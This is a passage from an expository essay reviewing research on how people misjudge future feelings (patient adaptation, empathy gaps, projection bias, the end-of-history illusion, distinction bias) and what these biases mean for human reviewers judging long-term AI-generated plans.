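People who have recovered from an illness may be the best judges of life with it, since they have lived both with and without it. Researchers can test this with colostomy patients, because some later have the operation reversed. In a colostomy, surgeons bring part of the large intestine to an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag outside the body.

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail and 567 members of the public online. One hundred of the patients had since regained normal bowel function. The researchers used a time trade-off, asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy for the rest of it.

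Loewenstein and Ubel report that current colostomy patients, imagining they had ten years to live, would give up a median of 18 of those 120 months to live without a colostomy. The median patient therefore valued ten years with a colostomy as much as eight and a half healthy years, or each year at 0.85 of a healthy one. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

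Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied less on memory than on a theory of what a colostomy must do to someone's life, which was all the public had to go on. Transplant patients show the same tendency. One group of diabetic patients who received a new pancreas and kidney rated their quality of life at an average of 5.23 before the operation and 7 after it. A year later, they rated their life before the operation at 3.14.

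But the former colostomy patients may have remembered correctly. Their colostomies had all been reversible, and the Happier Lives Institute cites a later study in which people with reversible operations of this kind were less satisfied with their lives than people with permanent ones. That fits Gilbert and Ebert's finding that people grow fonder of what they cannot change. The former patients may therefore have been less happy with their colostomies than the current patients, many of whom presumably expected to keep theirs. To settle this, researchers would have to question the same people before and after the reversal.

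Both explanations make it harder to learn about a way of life from people who have left it, who may misremember it or may have experienced it differently from those who stayed.

### Disability and unemployment over the years

Riis and colleagues didn't know how happy their patients had been before falling ill. National panel surveys can provide this kind of baseline because the same people answer them every year, including many who later become disabled or lose their jobs.

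A German panel of almost 40,000 people included 679 who became disabled and who answered the survey for an average of about seven years before and seven years after. A British panel of about 27,000 included 272, who answered for an average of about three and a half years before and five years after. Happiness in the two groups fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. A fall of 1.27 standard deviations would take an average person to roughly the bottom tenth of the population.

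These results conflict with the popular belief that people get used to almost anything. Much of that belief comes from a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners with people who had spinal cord injuries. The injured people were happier than one might expect, but their happiness was still more than three quarters of a standard deviation below the control group's. Jennifer Gilbert notes in *Adaptation to disability*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, that researchers in the more optimistic studies treated high well-being as a return to the earlier level.

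The dialysis study also conflicts less with the panels than it appears to. Patients rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and healthy people rated theirs at 1.3. The sample was so small that the true difference could be half a standard deviation, about as large as the smaller falls in the panels.

Even so, people can exaggerate a loss that is real and lasting. The healthy people expected their mood on dialysis to be 1.05 points lower than in their typical week, but the measured gap between the two groups was 0.13.

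Researchers disagree about how much of their earlier well-being people regain after becoming disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people regain about 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, analyzed men aged 21 to 58 in the German panel and concluded that they eventually return to their earlier level. The 679 people who had shown little recovery came from the same panel, so the conclusion depends partly on whom researchers include and how they model the years after onset.

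More recent studies mostly find a large drop and a partial recovery. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in the United Kingdom who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their ratings of both health and life satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered. Life satisfaction recovered more than health, as one would expect if people learn to live with a condition that doesn't go away. In Australia, Lucas and Chopik (2021) also found a large drop in life satisfaction, which was just as large among people who had more social support before they became disabled.

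Some of the apparent adaptation may be physical recovery, which can look like a change of attitude when a study combines people with temporary and lasting difficulties. Köhler and Vanhoutte (2024), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who developed difficulty with at least one everyday activity, such as dressing. On average, their well-being worsened fairly little, by 0.11 standard deviations for life satisfaction, 0.23 for quality of life and 0.27 for depression. But people whose difficulty was temporary returned to their earlier level of well-being, while those with a lasting difficulty declined markedly and adapted much less.

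Unemployment can have lasting effects too. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues) used twenty years of German panel data to test whether people return to their usual satisfaction after major events. The data were consistent with a full return after marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but showed little sign of one for men who stayed unemployed. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that satisfaction generally fell further with repeated spells of unemployment, whereas people were more satisfied after a second divorce than after their first.

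"Consistent with a full return" doesn't mean that everyone recovered. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, which also uses German data, reports that people did not fully recover from divorce, the death of a spouse or unemployment. Their satisfaction had already been lower for years before the event, so a researcher who uses the year just before it as the baseline will overestimate the recovery. People also differed widely, and an average can include some who barely suffered and others who never recovered.

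A reviewer who has learned only that people adapt could therefore approve a plan that does lasting harm. She would also need to know what kind of change the plan makes. Even then, the evidence may not apply directly, because the unemployed people in these panels lost their jobs while most of their neighbors kept theirs. That may be worse than living in a society where nobody needs a job.

### Whether patients use the scale differently

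A patient's ratings can recover even if her feelings don't. Suppose a woman used to rate a day without nausea 0, for ordinary. After a year of illness, she rates such a day 2, for very pleasant. Because she now uses the numbers differently, a researcher who compares her ratings with a healthy person's will think she has adapted more than she has.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients and healthy people disagreed because the scales were vague, though they doubted it. They cited earlier work in which the two groups disagreed even more when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If vague scales had caused the disagreement, clear definitions should have reduced it.

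People do sometimes change the standard they use for ratings. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which older people had a different idea of "perfect health" from younger people, and so reported less decline than they would have if they had kept the same standard.

Lacey and colleagues tested whether such shifts explain the gap between patients and the public. They asked people with diabetes, people with emphysema (a lung disease that causes breathlessness) and healthy people to rate the quality of life with one of the two diseases from 0 to 100. Everyone first rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If illness had made patients give higher ratings in general, they should have rated these circumstances higher than healthy people did. Loewenstein and Ubel report that they did not, but that they still rated life with their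 own disease higher.

Patients also ranked their disease as less severe relative to the other circumstances. This is stronger evidence, because adding ten points to every rating would leave the order unchanged. But the test concerns how people rate conditions, most of which they were only imagining. A patient could rate a long commute as she always did and still use a different standard for her own mood at a given moment.

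Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, found that how raters distinguished between health conditions depended on how their own health compared with those conditions. Someone's rating of a disease therefore depends partly on their own health, so patients and healthy people may rate it differently even if they use the scale as a whole in the same way.

Patients might also tell researchers they are happier than they are. To check, a team that included Ubel telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. The callers told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same average satisfaction with life, although it was more closely related to satisfaction with health in the clinic group. Those patients were apparently thinking about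 their illness, but it didn't change their average answer.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that most of the adaptation is real, and the Happier Lives Institute also doubts that shifting scales are a serious problem. The panel results also suggest that scales don't shift without limit. If disabled people simply got used to a lower standard, their ratings should have climbed back within a few years, but many stayed low. If their standards did drop somewhat, they lost more than their ratings indicate.

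### Whether adaptation makes a loss acceptable

Hardly anyone would conclude that kidney failure does little harm, even if dialysis patients really do feel almost as good as healthy people. The disagreement is about what a good life consists of, and better measurement of moods can't settle it.

Loewenstein and Ubel distinguish two standards for measuring how good something is. "Decision utility" is based on what people choose or would give up for it, as in time trade-offs. "Experience utility" is based on how people feel while living with it, as in mood ratings.

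Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who revived the idea of experience utility, distrusted what healthy people say about illness. In a lecture on health policy, Kahneman (2008) argued that when sighted people are asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid blindness, their answers mainly reflect fear. A blind person's day may contain little of what sighted people fear.

Loewenstein and Ubel agree that choices based on such mistakes are a poor guide. Some people in one survey said they would rather die than live with a colostomy, although most people who have one feel nearly as good as everyone else. But Loewenstein and Ubel also oppose relying on moods alone, because a government that did so might see no reason to prevent kidney failure or paraplegia and might spend its money elsewhere.

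Loewenstein and Ubel rely above all on what patients themselves would give up for better health. Current colostomy patients reported normal moods but would trade 15 percent of their remaining life for normal bowels, and many dialysis patients in a 1976 study would have given up more than half of theirs for working kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel infer that people value things that don't affect their moods, such as being able to travel or work, even if they seldom do either.

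However, patients might offer years of their lives partly because they expect more happiness from health than it would bring. The dialysis patients in Michigan and the people waiting for a kidney transplant both overestimated how good they would feel if they were healthy. Patients' answers would then reflect both what they value and a forecasting error, and the trade-off alone can't separate the two.

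Loewenstein and Ubel partly answer this with an experiment. It used an exercise that had previously led people to rate life with a disability more favorably, but participants were no less willing to accept a shorter life, or a risk of death, to avoid disability. So correcting the forecast doesn't necessarily change the choice. But the participants were imagining the disabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what patients would choose if they knew how healthy people really feel.

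Another experiment suggests that people care about more than the sum of their moods. Participants compared two patients who both spent their last 30 days in intensive care, one with less pain, more control over treatment and surroundings, and more support for the family. They could shorten that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. The median participant gave up 8.3 months of life for one month with all three improvements. That is hard to explain if people value a month only for the feelings in it, although they may also have judged the exchange badly.

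For public decisions, Loewenstein and Ubel propose a process close to the one Dalrymple and Ammann want for AI plans. A random sample of citizens would learn from experts how people in various circumstances actually feel, discuss it at leisure and then decide by whatever criteria they choose. The first step is difficult because, as Loewenstein and Ubel admit, nobody has found a way to make someone without a colostomy appreciate what it is like to have got used to one.

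The economist Amartya Sen argued that someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to want little and to enjoy small mercies. If a government judged her life by her contentment, it would overlook her hunger or her lack of schooling. He therefore wanted to judge lives by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be.

Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, made a related argument about preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's indifference is no reason to think he loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he is indifferent only because he can't have them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing what one wants, as someone who decides to live simply might do.

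The patients only partly fit Elster's description, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes, because colostomy patients still want normal bowels. Their moods have recovered more than their preferences have changed. They were once healthy, so they can say what they miss, unlike the people in Sen's example who have been poor all their lives. A patient who is content but would still give up a year and a half of her life to have normal bowels again is telling others that something is missing, even if she overestimates how much happier she would be with it.

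Many disabled people say they don't want to be cured. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating such statements as sour grapes. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that being disabled is not in itself worse than not being disabled, and that prejudice and badly designed surroundings cause much of the harm. If outsiders count a disabled person's complaints as evidence that her life is bad, but explain away her contentment as adaptation, nothing she says could change their minds.

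The dialysis study gives Barnes's side some support. The healthy people predicted a life of mostly bad moods, and they were wrong, so it would be odd to trust outsiders' impressions of the rest of such a life without further argument. Their error need not come from prejudice, however, since the football fans made a similar one about their own weekends.

The panels don't show why satisfaction stayed low, which limits how far they count against Barnes. People who become disabled may lose income, work and friends, and a better society could prevent some of those losses. The panels also followed people who became disabled during the study. Barnes accepts that becoming disabled can be hard, and a fall in satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence about people who have been disabled since birth.

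People born into an AI-planned world would be in a similar position, with no earlier life to compare theirs with. If they were content, a reviewer could take that as good evidence about their feelings, but would still have to ask what they could do and whether they could change their society if they wanted to. Asking them what they would give up to live as people did before the plan would help less than it does with patients, because they would have to imagine that life. Even dialysis patients, who had once been healthy, overestimated how good health would feel.

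## Hunger, cold and pain: judging one state from another

Healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel much worse than it did. People who are comfortable often make the opposite mistake about hunger, cold or pain, and underestimate how bad they will feel. Someone who has just finished a huge dinner may say she will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat as much as usual.

That example comes from *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), which built on work by the economist George Loewenstein. He and his colleagues argued that people in one bodily or emotional state find it hard to imagine being in another, much as they struggle to understand what somebody else is feeling, and called this difficulty an empathy gap.

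The gap exists in both directions. Calm people underrate how strongly hunger, pain or curiosity will affect them. In one experiment that Read and van Leeuwen cite, people who had not yet put a hand in ice water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In another, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried the quiz and become curious.

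People who are already hungry or in pain tend to plan as if they will still feel that way later. A hungry shopper fills her cart with food she won't want after dinner. Read and van Leeuwen think such cases are rarer in daily life, because people spend little time in these states and seldom plan ahead while in them.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 people at work in Amsterdam, in banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops. Nobody was told it was an experiment. Each person chose a snack to be delivered a week later, from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Some chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. Everyone knew which of these times the snack would arrive.

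A week later, the researchers came back, pretended not to know what anyone had ordered, and let everyone choose again. The table shows how many of the 50 people in each row picked crisps, nuts or chocolate, which the researchers counted as unhealthy.

| Appetite when ordering | Appetite at delivery | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
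| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(The article gives slightly different figures for the two middle groups in different places. The last column is approximate, because it comes from the shares who changed their minds.)

People allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. Those expecting an afternoon delivery ordered an unhealthy snack 30 to 34 percentage points more often than those expecting one after lunch. But people who were hungry when they ordered also chose an unhealthy snack 18 to 22 points more often than those who were not, even though their current hunger would be irrelevant a week later. This effect was about the same size whether people expected to be hungry or full.

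Hunger is a very familiar feeling, and Read and van Leeuwen deliberately chose a situation as ordinary as going to a snack machine. The workers who ordered after lunch had probably been hungry that morning. Having recently been in a state evidently doesn't guarantee that people will judge it well once it has passed.

The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so tiredness in the late afternoon may explain some of the difference. The workers also chose snacks without predicting how much they would enjoy them, so the experiment shows a forecasting error only if their choices reflected what they expected to want.

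On the day itself, many people who had ordered fruit took something else. Read and van Leeuwen don't count this as an empathy gap, because it also happened among people who were equally hungry both times and could have judged their future appetite from their present one. They attribute it to the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate.

Suppose that fruit gives 25 units of benefit immediately and 200 later, that chocolate gives 100 immediately and 100 later, and that people count any future benefit at half its value. On the day they eat, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so they choose chocolate. A week earlier, all the benefits are in the future and count for half, which makes the fruit worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100, so they order fruit. These people may know exactly what they will want on the day, as may a smoker who promises to quit after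 one last cigarette.

A reviewer might likewise accept hardships in a plan because they start in twenty years, even if she correctly predicts how they will feel. Teaching her more about the hardships would not change that.

### Judging torture in comfort

People who decide how much suffering is acceptable are usually comfortable when they decide. This matters for laws against torture, because almost all legal definitions of torture require someone to judge how severe the pain is.

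In four experiments, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011, *What Constitutes Torture?*) asked people to judge interrogation tactics, such as exposing prisoners to cold or isolating them. Participants who were feeling a mild version of the same kind of pain at the time were more likely than the others to call the tactic torture or consider it unethical.

The difference alone doesn't show who was wrong, a question the fourth experiment addressed. People who are cold may overestimate what cold does to a prisoner, comfortable people may underestimate it, or both may be wrong. In a law article on the same problem, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein blame the comfortable judges. They argue that people who evaluate interrogation tactics are unlikely to be in pain, hungry or afraid at the time, and that American interrogation policy and international law therefore define torture too narrowly.

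Of the studies of empathy gaps described here, this one is the closest to the official review of a plan, because the participants judged whether a treatment was acceptable for other people. But the discomfort some of them felt was milder than a prisoner's, so even they may have underestimated how much the tactics hurt. The experiments also separate forecasts from moral views less cleanly than mood ratings would, because someone might condemn solitary confinement without having any opinion on how much it hurts.

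Suppose a plan would save energy by keeping homes at 14 °C in winter. A committee that reads it in a warm room will probably underrate the cold. Visiting a house at that temperature might help, if the members judged the plan while they were there. But people who judge a hardship while feeling it could also overrate it. Hungry workers in the snack experiment ordered as if they would be hungry, even for times when they expected to be full. People who vote during a food shortage may likewise give up too much for protection against hunger.

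### A formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned these observations into a model. By projection bias they mean that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. In the model, a forecast is a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

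Economists use "utility" to mean how much someone gets out of something. α is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the forecast is correct and 1 means the person expects to feel tomorrow exactly as she would today.

Suppose a man has just eaten, and another meal would be worth 2 to him now but 8 this evening, when he will be hungry. If α is 0.4, he expects the evening meal to be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, which is 2.4 too low. If he is instead hungry now and predicts what a meal will be worth once he is full, he expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is 2.4 too high. In general, the error is α times the difference between present and future utility.

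The snack orders fit this pattern if the workers who were equally hungry both times showed people's true tastes. The other two groups' choices fell between theirs. Using the percentages as a rough substitute for utilities gives an α of about 0.42 for people who were full and expected to be hungry, and about 0.35 for people who were hungry and expected to be full.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people predicted other people's tastes. Participants who were given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while those without a mug would pay an average of $1.85 for one. The difference arises because people get attached to what they own.

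Each group then guessed the other's price and could earn a reward for accuracy. The owners thought buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers thought owners would ask $4.39. Both groups adjusted in the right direction but only about halfway, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.45. A reviewer is in a similar position when she predicts how much people will value something they have and she doesn't.

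The formula can also produce overestimates of misery like those found in studies of illness. A healthy person is not used to dialysis, as a patient is, and if she gives her present state too much weight, she will predict too much misery. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such studies have other explanations, including people's focus on the illness. They find the experiments on hunger and ownership more convincing because fewer of these explanations apply.

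They also list ways in which the formula is too simple. A single α implies that people who are neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predict thirst and addiction equally well. It also doesn't allow full people to predict hunger well while hungry people predict fullness badly. Noise is a more serious exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated over time. The formula can't produce this mistake, because it always places the forecast between the present and the future utility.

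The model also assumes that people know which state they will be in. The Amsterdam workers knew they would be hungry at five o'clock. A reviewer reading about an AI-planned world may not know whether its inhabitants will be hurried, lonely or bored, so misconstrual could add to her error.

### Buying a car in the sun

Projection bias should do the most harm when people make a lasting decision in a passing mood. Suppose a woman is considering a $110 tent that will last for 100 days of use. A day with it is worth $1 to her on average, so the tent is worth $100 to her and she shouldn't buy it. But she is in the shop on a beautiful afternoon, when a day of camping seems worth $1.50. If α, the weight she gives her current mood, is 0.4, she expects each future day to be worth 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $1.50 = $1.20. She therefore values the tent at $120 and buys it.

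On a rainy day, she would undervalue the tent, so if she had only one chance to buy, she would be as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most shoppers can come back another day, and returning a purchase is harder than making one. Loewenstein and colleagues show that under these conditions people buy too much on average. The same should hold for votes on AI plans. If a planner can resubmit a rejected plan, and an approved plan is hard to undo, the planner needs the public to be in a favorable mood for only one vote.

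Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, looked for this kind of error in more than 40 million vehicle transactions. An earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, also covers four million home sales. According to that version, the weather at the time of purchase strongly influenced whether people chose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, which standard economic theory can't explain. Swimming pools and central air conditioning also added more to the price of a house when the buyer signed the contract in summer than in winter.

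Cars and houses last through many changes of weather, so the buyers seem to have given too much weight to the day or season when they bought. These were real purchases with a lot of money at stake, a clear advantage over the snack and mug experiments. But nobody asked the buyers what they expected to feel or how they felt later.

Busse and colleagues name three biases that could affect such purchases. A buyer may expect to enjoy a convertible in November as much as she would today, which is projection bias. She may care too much about driving it home in the sun, the same preference for immediate benefits that made people swap their fruit for chocolate. Or the sunshine may draw her attention to the folding roof. An earlier version of the paper named projection bias in its title, while the published title mentions only a "psychological effect".

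### Expecting one's values to stay the same

People's values and preferences, as well as their moods, can change over a decade. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness.

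Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some also rated how important each value had been to them ten years earlier, while others predicted their ratings for ten years ahead. The researchers then compared the changes people predicted with the changes remembered by people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. The difference was smaller at higher ages but still present among people over 50. Studies of personality and of preferences, such as favorite foods and hobbies, gave similar results.

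However, nobody checked these people's predictions against how much they had changed ten years later. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with data from MIDUS, an American survey that measured the same people about a decade apart. Their measure of similarity, on which higher values mean less change, was 0.52 for the real change in MIDUS, 0.51 for the change their own participants remembered and 0.65 for the change their own participants predicted.

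That makes the memories look accurate and the predictions too low. But the two surveys used different personality questionnaires, and they also differed in a way that makes the illusion more likely to appear. People answer a questionnaire slightly differently each time even if they haven't changed, so their scores from two sessions years apart differ partly by chance. Someone who rates her present and future selves in one sitting is less likely to vary in this way.

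The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which Berreby reported. Someone can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose a woman thinks each of five preferences has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. She should expect one or two to change, but her best guess for each one is still that it will stay the same, so her answers will add up to no change.

To answer this kind of objection, Quoidbach and colleagues simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. The predictions were again lower than the memories. They didn't repeat this check for values or preferences, though, and their supplement suggests that the objection has some merit. People had answered the preference questions on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced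 to "same" or "different". The standardized effect was 0.19 with the reduced answers but only 0.06 with the original ones, which had let people express some doubt.

In a last study of the illusion, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see a concert next week by the band that had been their favorite ten years ago. Jarrett thought this comparison unfair because the second group knew what had happened in those ten years. Their band might have made bad albums, or they might have seen it many times.

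In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) later compared people's predictions with what happened, using three rounds of MIDUS about nine years apart. In each round, the 2,390 participants rated their present lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their ratings for ten years ahead. On average, younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement and older people expected too much decline, while average satisfaction hardly changed. Overall, 38 percent of participants predicted the right amount of change, 36 percent too little and 26 percent too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people had not underestimated change.

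Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Average satisfaction can stay the same while some people become more satisfied and others less. People underestimated the size of the change in their own satisfaction, whether up or down, by an average of 0.15 points.

Both descriptions fit the percentages, since most people didn't expect too little change, but among those who were wrong, more expected too little than too much. An average error of 0.15 points on a 0-to-10 scale is small, and random variation in people's answers could account for part of it. Life satisfaction also differs from values, and people may find it easier to imagine being happier than wanting different things.

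Oleg Urminsky of the University of Chicago and colleagues compared predicted, actual and remembered change, including change in values. People underestimated how much they changed, both when predicting and when looking back. If people remember less change than occurred, the 2013 comparison may have understated the prediction error, contrary to Jarrett's suspicion. But people mainly overlooked changes for the worse and expected too much improvement, so they didn't simply believe they would stay the same.

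The illusion may also vary between cultures. The British Psychological Society describes research by Haas and Omura in which about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans differed in how susceptible they were to it. However, their first study compared predictions with memories, as the original research had.

The evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is therefore weaker than the evidence that people who are full underestimate hunger. If people do underestimate changes in their values, a reviewer of a forty-year plan may judge the plan by what people want now and overlook how it would feel to people whose wants have changed.

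## University housing and paired choices: comparing futures side by side

A reviewer would usually have at least two futures to compare, as in Dalrymple's proposal, where voters read about both the plan and the status quo. Comparing futures changes what people pay attention to, and in several experiments it made their forecasts worse.

### Harvard's housing lottery

Harvard randomly assigns first-year students to the houses where they will live for the next three years. Students move in with roommates they already have, so the draw determines the building and its location but leaves much of their social life as it was. Shortly before the draw, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked students to predict how happy they would be overall a year later in various houses. After that year, the researchers asked them how happy they were. Wilson and Gilbert give the averages on a scale from 1 (unhappy)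 to 7 (happy).

| House | Forecast | Report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 3.43 | 5.37 | −1.94 |
| Desirable | 5.96 | 5.45 | +0.51 |

The students expected a desirable house to make them about two and a half points happier than an undesirable one, but the actual difference was 0.08 points. This result is less affected by self-selection than those about breakups or California, because a lottery assigned the houses and students who care a lot about architecture couldn't choose the handsome ones.

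Asked directly what mattered to them, the students put social life, community and roommates first (The Harvard Crimson, 2010). But their forecasts depended much more on how they rated the houses' physical features, such as beauty and location, than on how they rated the social ones. A year later, their happiness depended much more on the social features.

Dunn and colleagues attribute this to the isolation effect, in which people comparing options ignore what the options share and focus on how they differ. The Happier Lives Institute treats it as a form of focalism that arises in comparisons. The students would have the same roommates in every house, so they left roommates out of the comparison. This is harmless when they only need to pick the best house, but it distorts their forecasts of happiness, because a student with good roommates will probably have a good year even in an ugly building.

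In a second experiment, some students listed the houses' similarities and differences, in one order or the other, before forecasting. Those who considered the similarities last gave more weight to social life in their forecasts. Wilson and Gilbert add that a comparison could even improve forecasts if it varied the right feature, such as by having students imagine different roommates in the same house. Whoever picks the options therefore has some control over what people notice. If an AI planner offers three versions of a city that differ only in transport, reviewers will probably expect transport to matter a great deal.

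The isolation effect may not be the whole explanation. Most of the error came from predictions about the bad houses, but if students had only given too much weight to buildings, they should have been about as wrong about the good ones. Students who drew a bad house couldn't exchange it, and people tend to grow fonder of what they can't change. Some students may also have misread the question and predicted how they would feel about the house rather than about life in general, as Levine and colleagues found participants did in other studies.

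### Joint and separate evaluation

People choosing a home usually look at several, then live in one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) call comparing options "joint evaluation" and considering one option alone "separate evaluation." They define distinction bias as the tendency of people comparing options to overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone living with just one.

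The explanation is that people judge an amount differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside others. Most people who see one amount can tell whether it is good or bad, meaning above or below zero or some other reference point, but they have little idea how good or bad. As the amount rises, their feelings jump at the reference point and hardly change elsewhere. People who see several amounts at once can easily tell them apart, so their predicted feelings rise more steadily. They overestimate the effect of a difference wherever their predictions change more with the amount than the feelings of someone who sees only one.

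The bias should therefore be strongest for differences of degree, where both options lie on the same side of the reference point. Salaries of $60,000 and $70,000 are both decent, and someone who earns one of them rarely thinks about the other. In a difference of kind, the options lie on opposite sides of the reference point. An interesting job and a tedious one feel different even to a person who has never compared them, so comparing them should exaggerate the difference less. The same attribute can produce either sort of difference. Returns of 2 and 20 percent are both gains, but to an investor who knows that the average is 11 percent, one is a disappointment and the other a success.

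Hsee and Zhang first tested this with 249 students, who imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four outcomes and predicted how happy each would make them. Four other groups considered one outcome each.

| Copies sold | Comparing all four (1 to 9) | Considering only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

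Students who compared the sales figures rated 240 copies 5.2 points above 80, but the ratings from groups who saw a single number differed by only 0.7. The students who compared underestimated the step from 0 to 80, putting it at 1.7 points when the single-number groups differed by 5.0. Hsee and Zhang allow for such underestimates when two options are close together relative to the others shown. The largest discrepancy in the table is in the rating of 80 copies, which seemed pleasant by itself and unpleasant next to 240. A reviewer might similarly think a modest but good plan would make people miserable because she read it alongside an extravagant one.

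Nobody in this study sold a book, so it can't show which group was right. The students who compared may also have spread their answers across the scale just to indicate the order. A second study, with 360 students, included the real, though slight, experience of reading a list of 10 or 25 words that were either positive, such as "love", or negative, such as "hatred". Students who compared all four tasks expected the longer negative list to feel worse than the shorter one (3.33 against 4.00) and the longer positive list to feel better (6.73 against 6.03). Among students who read only one list, length made no significant difference. But the students who compared predicted a difference of 2.03 points between 10 negative and 10 positive words, very close to the actual difference of 2.07.

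Another group predicted how they would feel after reading a single list, without seeing the alternatives. Their forecasts resembled the readers' reports, which suggests that the error came from comparing lists rather than from forecasting itself.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated both studies with 824 online workers. The poem result replicated for differences of both degree and kind. The word result did not, because people who compared the tasks didn't consistently overestimate the effect of a longer list. These participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the original students read them, which may have mattered. Still, only the word study was meant to compare forecasts with something people had actually done, since everybody in the poem study only imagined the outcome.

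### The bigger chocolate

Hsee and Zhang's third experiment is the most relevant to a vote, because it involved choices as well as forecasts. Each of 243 students at a Chinese university either chose between two short tasks or was assigned one. One task was to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. The tasks therefore differed in the amount of chocolate and the kind of memory.

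Some students chose for themselves, and others chose for strangers. Those choosing for strangers were told to make them as happy as possible and knew that the strangers would never hear of the other option. The table shows feelings on a scale from −4 to +4.

| | Failure, large chocolate | Success, small chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it, for themselves or for strangers | 65% | 35% |
| Feeling of students who had no choice | −0.71 | 2.41 |
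| Feeling of students who chose it themselves | 0.09 | 2.61 |

Most students picked the option that felt much worse. Students choosing for strangers predicted that the large chocolate would give 2.2 points more pleasure than the small one. Students who received the large one enjoyed it slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who made the predictions were right that writing about a success would feel better, and if anything underestimated by how much.

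When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 other students only which option would make people happier, 66 percent named the failure with the large chocolate. This suggests that the students who chose that option expected it to be more pleasant, and did not just take it because, perhaps, turning down the bigger chocolate seemed irrational. The error seems to have faded once the comparison was over. Just before they started writing, students who had chosen the failure for themselves predicted an overall feeling of 0.24, close to the 0.09 they later reported.

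Choosing for strangers who will know only one option is close to what a reviewer does for people born into an AI-planned world, and these choosers had no selfish reason to choose badly. But the whole experience lasted only minutes. Hsee and Zhang extend the argument to salaries and house sizes without testing it there. People may react differently to an extra room over twenty years than to 10 grams of chocolate. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Anvari and colleagues' study, which did not include this experiment.

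### What people miss when they see one option

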